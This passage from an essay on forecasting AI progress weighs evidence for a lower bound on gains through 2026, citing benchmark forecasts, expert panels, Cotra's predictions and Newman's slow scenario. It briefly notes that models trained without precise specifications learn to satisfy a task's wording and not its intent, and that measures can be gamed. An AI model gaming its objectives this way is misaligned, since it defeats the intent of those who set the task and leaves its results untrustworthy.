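The speed of progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024, and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Navier–Stokes result came in 2026.

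Patel also came to see AI research as an even better target for AI than mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so a long list of proved conjectures is worth less to them than a new theory. AI companies mostly want recipes that work, and they can test a recipe by checking whether the loss falls. Many advances may also have been possible some time before anyone found them. Patel describes AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI is good at this kind of search. At Anthropic, Claude was leading more than 26% of research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February.

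In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as Patel's video editor. But Patel's view of how long this weakness will last has changed. If AI takes over AI research, it may find a better way to learn, just as earlier advances spread beyond the tasks that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and they first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems.

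The AI researcher Cindy Wu objects that this skips the hard part, turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can pursue without gaming it. Patel suggests measures that would be difficult to game, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests of general ability, but a test that takes months to run gives researchers far less feedback than a loss curve does, so Wu's objection still applies to the kind of learning that current models lack.

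Models have improved rapidly for years without learning on the job, and this is the important fact for setting a floor. They still have this weakness, and it may keep AI out of many occupations, but it hasn't prevented gains on the measures that forecasters use. Patel's new forecast is weak support for a floor because it concerns how fast progress might be if AI research goes well, and a floor must also hold if research goes badly.

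### Progress where answers can be checked

The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They are often counted among the skeptics, but they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and think people and institutions will change more slowly than the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed many users that year might have misunderstood it.

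RL would be expected to produce a wide gap like this, because it needs something to score the attempts. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, adds that writing the scoring rules is itself expensive. In chip design, a typical processor project has about three engineers who specify and test the design for every one who creates it. Few experts in other fields know how to write such precise specifications, and without them a model learns to satisfy the wording of the task rather than its intent. Pure mathematics is the best case, because a theorem's statement is already an exact specification, which mathematicians have examined for decades. Kruer concludes that models generalize well only to tasks close to those they trained on, but gives no date by which this should become obvious.

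The most direct evidence comes from a project by Kapoor and colleagues that tests AI on long, messy tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents researched the subjects of two AI papers, and some of those papers' authors reviewed the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, one agent's paper got a 2 and the other a 1. One reviewer found the experiments "bizarre". The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. Both found the writing dense and unclear.

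Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging an AI's attempt at their own subject. Rejection from a leading conference is also normal for human researchers. But the flaws the reviewers describe are basic failures of judgment. People surveyed for the study had given a median probability of 30% that such a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the result was not very surprising.

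Ord makes a similar point about mathematics in an essay that Patel quotes. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover important new fields, though it is starting to automate proof. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Both are right, but a lower bound on progress depends heavily on the measure. A bound based on the number of solved problems would look very strong, while one based on new theories would have almost no record to support it.

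Results on everyday work are also mixed. ShellBench, released in late November 2026, tests agents on 100 tasks amid ordinary emails, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that even with the leading models, agents failed to complete four tasks in ten on average. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. If that is close to the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon, the horizon for this work is only around three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

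A task can also be hard even when its answer can be checked. The same OpenAI agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. Programmers can test that code, so the agents must struggle for another reason, perhaps the size of the code or the lack of similar examples in their training.

These figures measure how good AI is at open-ended work today, and low scores don't show that it has stopped improving. AI can get better at open-ended work even as it falls further behind its performance in software and mathematics. METR, for example, judged that models' designs for new AI evaluations improved within a year, although none was useful yet. Forecasters can reasonably set a lower bound on further gains in open-ended work, but it should be below the one for software and mathematics and have wider error bars, because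 hardly anyone has measured the same open-ended tasks over several years.

### Undated arguments and the chance of a stall

The events of 2026 should lower a forecaster's confidence only in the theories that made them unlikely. For example, a forecaster might have begun the year with 20% confidence that current methods were close to their limit. If that theory gave a 10% chance of as much progress as 2026 brought, and the alternatives gave 50%, the forecaster's confidence in it should now be about 5%. These numbers are invented, but they fairly illustrate how much the mathematics results should lower confidence in a theory like Lunt's.

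A theory that puts the limit at some unspecified later time predicted the events of 2026 as well as its rivals did, so the probability assigned to it stays at 20%. But without a date, the theory has less effect on a near-term floor. If the limit is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, that 20% becomes a 4% chance that it arrives in the next two. This is just below the 5% at which an immediate stall would remove a 95% floor on gains, and a stall partway through the two years would lower the floor less. To lower the floor much further, a skeptic would need a reason to expect the limit by 2028 rather than in the 2030s. Ruthenis, Ord, and Kapoor and colleagues don't offer one, and Nesov's range only begins in 2028.

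## How have forecasters' low-end estimates fared?

Nobody can grade a skeptic who gives no date, but many other forecasters have given dates and ranges, and the low end of each range is a lower bound. If a forecaster is 80% confident that a score will land between two values, and splits the remaining 20% evenly above and below the range, they are 90% confident that the score will be at least the lower value. The score should fall below it about one time in ten.

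### The MATH and MMLU contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The third tests whether models can recognize actions in videos, and the fourth tests whether they can recognize images that have been deliberately altered.

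| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (altered images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU results were both far into the upper tail of the forecasts. The altered-image result was toward the lower tail, at a value the forecasters had given non-negligible probability.

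The MATH floor came within a day of failing, although it looks like the safest of the four. Google's Minerva model set the record of 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the best score had been about 7%, almost unchanged from the previous summer, so any floor above 7% would have failed if the deadline had been one day earlier.

Steinhardt also made personal forecasts for June 2023, and these did much better. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt thinks most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be. If a range is too narrow, its floor is too high, but this error goes unnoticed while results keep landing near or above the top of the range.

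The 169 experts and superforecasters in a larger 2022 tournament had the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades their forecasts for MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the date of the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7% probability, and experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, the year it won one.

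### Forecasts for 2025

By late 2024 forecasters had seen several years of surprises, and many people were saying that AI had hit a wall. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. They were an unusually bullish group, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The final results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

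| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

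Respondents gave 684 usable ranges for the five benchmarks, and the actual results fell outside about 19% of them, almost exactly the expected 20%. Epoch AI doesn't separate results above a range from results below it. But on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high, the result fell outside just 13% of the ranges. So at most 13% of the low-end estimates for that benchmark were too high, which is close to the expected 10%.

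The respondents were worse at forecasting how the public would react. They expected 2% of Americans to call computers or technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. That result fell outside 27% of the respondents' ranges, probably in most cases because the low end was too high, since the result was so far below the median forecast. They underestimated revenue, expecting $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined when the actual annualized figure was $30.4 billion.

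OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low, and those made afterwards were somewhat too high. A lower bound based on the later forecasts would have been riskier, even though those forecasters had better information.

Simple trend lines did about as well as people. In a back-test, Ho and colleagues extended the trend in capability scores forward from September 2024 and slightly underestimated the following year's scores, probably because reasoning models were arriving. They chose that date as the worst case for their method, but it is the worst case only for missing a speed-up. Testing a lower bound requires a start date just before a stall, and their record doesn't contain one. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current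 trend. They also failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for the coming year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra had overestimated almost every benchmark in 2025. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

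The 15 hours was therefore a lower bound with 80% confidence, and the best models easily passed it, reaching about 40 hours by November. After Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour result in February, Cotra decided the forecast had been too low and guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess now looks too high. Like the forecast that overshot after o3, it was made just after a jump.

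Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was more accurate. The median forecast was a rise from 154 to 169. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, and newer models have since scored higher.

Cotra also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded them in mid-August:

| Task, with about 80% confidence | Status in August 2026 |
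|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not yet, but on track |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear |

Cotra expected to get four of the five right, and that is still possible. Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected. But planning a party, the most modest item on the list, was among the last to be settled. The models seemed able to do each part of the job, but Cotra knew of no clear case of an AI doing all of it.

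The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of over 300 experts, which has forecast slower progress. Its members predicted how their fellow panelists would describe AI progress at the end of 2030. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert expected 28% to choose "slow" and 23% "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". These figures are predicted vote shares, not probabilities, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) points out. The institute first presented them as probabilities but has since corrected the wording. An expert could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 28% of colleagues to choose "slow". None of the options was a stall, so the 28% can't be used as the probability of one.

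Some of LEAP's other forecasts already look too low. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the most cautious quarter gave 30% or less. If the chance were the same every year, the median forecast would imply less than a 10% chance by the end of 2026. By November 2026, AI had helped to solve two of these problems: the Navier–Stokes problem, as Patel recounts, and the Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson reports.

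In spring 2026, LEAP asked for the longest task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That result was already close to the median forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year.

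### Newman's slow scenario, two years on

Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* is a rare attempt to describe a lower bound directly. It describes the slowest AI progress through 2035 that Newman could make a good argument for in early 2025, barring catastrophe or a deliberate pause. Only a few of its claims have dates, and the rest describe the whole decade.

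| Claim in the slow scenario | Record to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models in 2025 or 2026 bring a smaller leap than GPT-4 did | OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15 in 2026, against 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Right for 2025, too low for 2026 |
| Agents give mostly poor results in 2025 and are still unproven after 2030 | Agents finish week-long software tasks but still fail many office tasks | Too low for software |
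| Tasks that take people more than a few hours prove especially hard | Time horizon of about 40 hours | Too low |
| Gains stay limited to tasks with clear right answers | Gains are largest there, with some improvement elsewhere | Roughly right so far |
| AI speeds up AI researchers only about twofold | Estimates from spring 2026 run from just under twofold to fourfold | Already reached |
| Budgets may stop growing exponentially | Large data centers are still opening, though AI shares have fallen | Hasn't happened |
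| Models can't absorb new knowledge after training | Still largely true | Right so far |
| No Earth-shaking impact by 2035 | Nine years remain | Not due |

The claim about long tasks failed by the widest margin. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI completed software projects that would take people months or years and whose results software could check.

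Estimates of the research speed-up are much less certain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate of twofold for coding alone, while the average in an April survey of Anthropic staff was fourfold. Another estimate, for all the labor in AI research, was 1.7-fold. METR's experiment had measured only a 1.04- to 1.2-fold speed-up in coding, though METR thought that figure was biased downward because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

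Newman's scenario has held as a lower bound so far, since nothing in the table has turned out worse. In software and mathematics, existing models already beat it, and they will still exist in 2035. Its other claims could still prove wrong over the next eight or nine years.

Newman's floor held up better than the explanation behind it. The scenario assumed that moving past tasks of a few hours would require new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models, which arrive only every few years. Models got past that point within about a year, mostly through more of the same kinds of training. The explanation therefore gave forecasters little warning of how far progress would exceed the floor.

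### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known overestimates are about self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Yet at the end of 2024, according to the institute, autonomous vehicles provided only 0.27% of American rideshare trips. LEAP's median expert expects 20% by the end of 2030, which would require the share to double every year for six years.

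Ford and Musk were making promises rather than giving low-end estimates. But a cautious listener who had discounted Musk's figure of a million by 90% would still have been badly wrong. Cars could handle most journeys well before they were safe enough to drive with no one at the wheel. The number of trips also depends on regulators and on how many cars a company builds, so it understates progress in the technology.

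Company leaders have made similar predictions about AI in general. In December 2024 Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has a year left, but today's models still can't do many ordinary jobs.

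*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions to test properly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The gap then seems to have narrowed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the same group wrote that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo shortened an estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By April 2026, an outside count, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), classed 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind schedule, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable.

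Particular events are harder to predict than scores. The yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, and 23 missed outright. Most such forecasts say something will happen within a year, so presumably most of the misses were things that didn't happen in time.

### No failures in twelve tries

Twelve of these results can be compared with the low end of a forecast range: four benchmarks in June 2022, two in June 2023, five in 2025, and the time horizon for 2026. None fell below the low end when Steinhardt's forecasts are used for June 2023 and the typical respondent's for 2025.

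Twelve floors without a failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each floor had a 90% chance of holding and the tests were independent, there would still have been a 28% chance of no failures. Even if each had a 22% chance of failing, the chance of no failures would have been 5%. The tests weren't independent, since a single release such as o3 can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. If the twelve results are worth only four independent ones, the record doesn't rule out a failure rate of about one half. The MATH floor also might well have failed if its deadline had been one day earlier.

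The choice of questions also makes low-end estimates more likely to hold. Researchers build benchmarks that current models fail but later ones might pass, and companies then train their models to do well on them. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify for a forecast are also disproportionately easy for AI. Altered images, where progress fell short of the 2022 forecast, and the birthday party are useful exceptions, because neither matches as closely what companies were trying to improve.

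The size of the shortfalls is more informative than their number. In 2025, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 78% as much as the median survey respondent expected, and progress on the measures in *AI 2027* was 65% as fast as predicted. A lower bound set at half the expected gain would have held in both cases, and on the other four benchmarks in the 2025 survey. This is reasonable evidence of how far progress can fall short of expectations in a year when methods and investment are still producing gains.

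These forecasts all resolved during the same run of growth, so their record is not evidence about how likely a stall is. A forecaster who put the yearly chance of a stall at zero would have scored slightly better than one who put it at 5%, regardless of which was right about the risk.

The 2022 tournament shows that a floor set well below the median forecast can still be too high when a technology fails to take off. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. The institute reports that the actual figure was 0.01 million. A floor at half the superforecasters' median would have been 16 times the actual figure, and a floor at a tenth of the median would have been about three times the actual figure.
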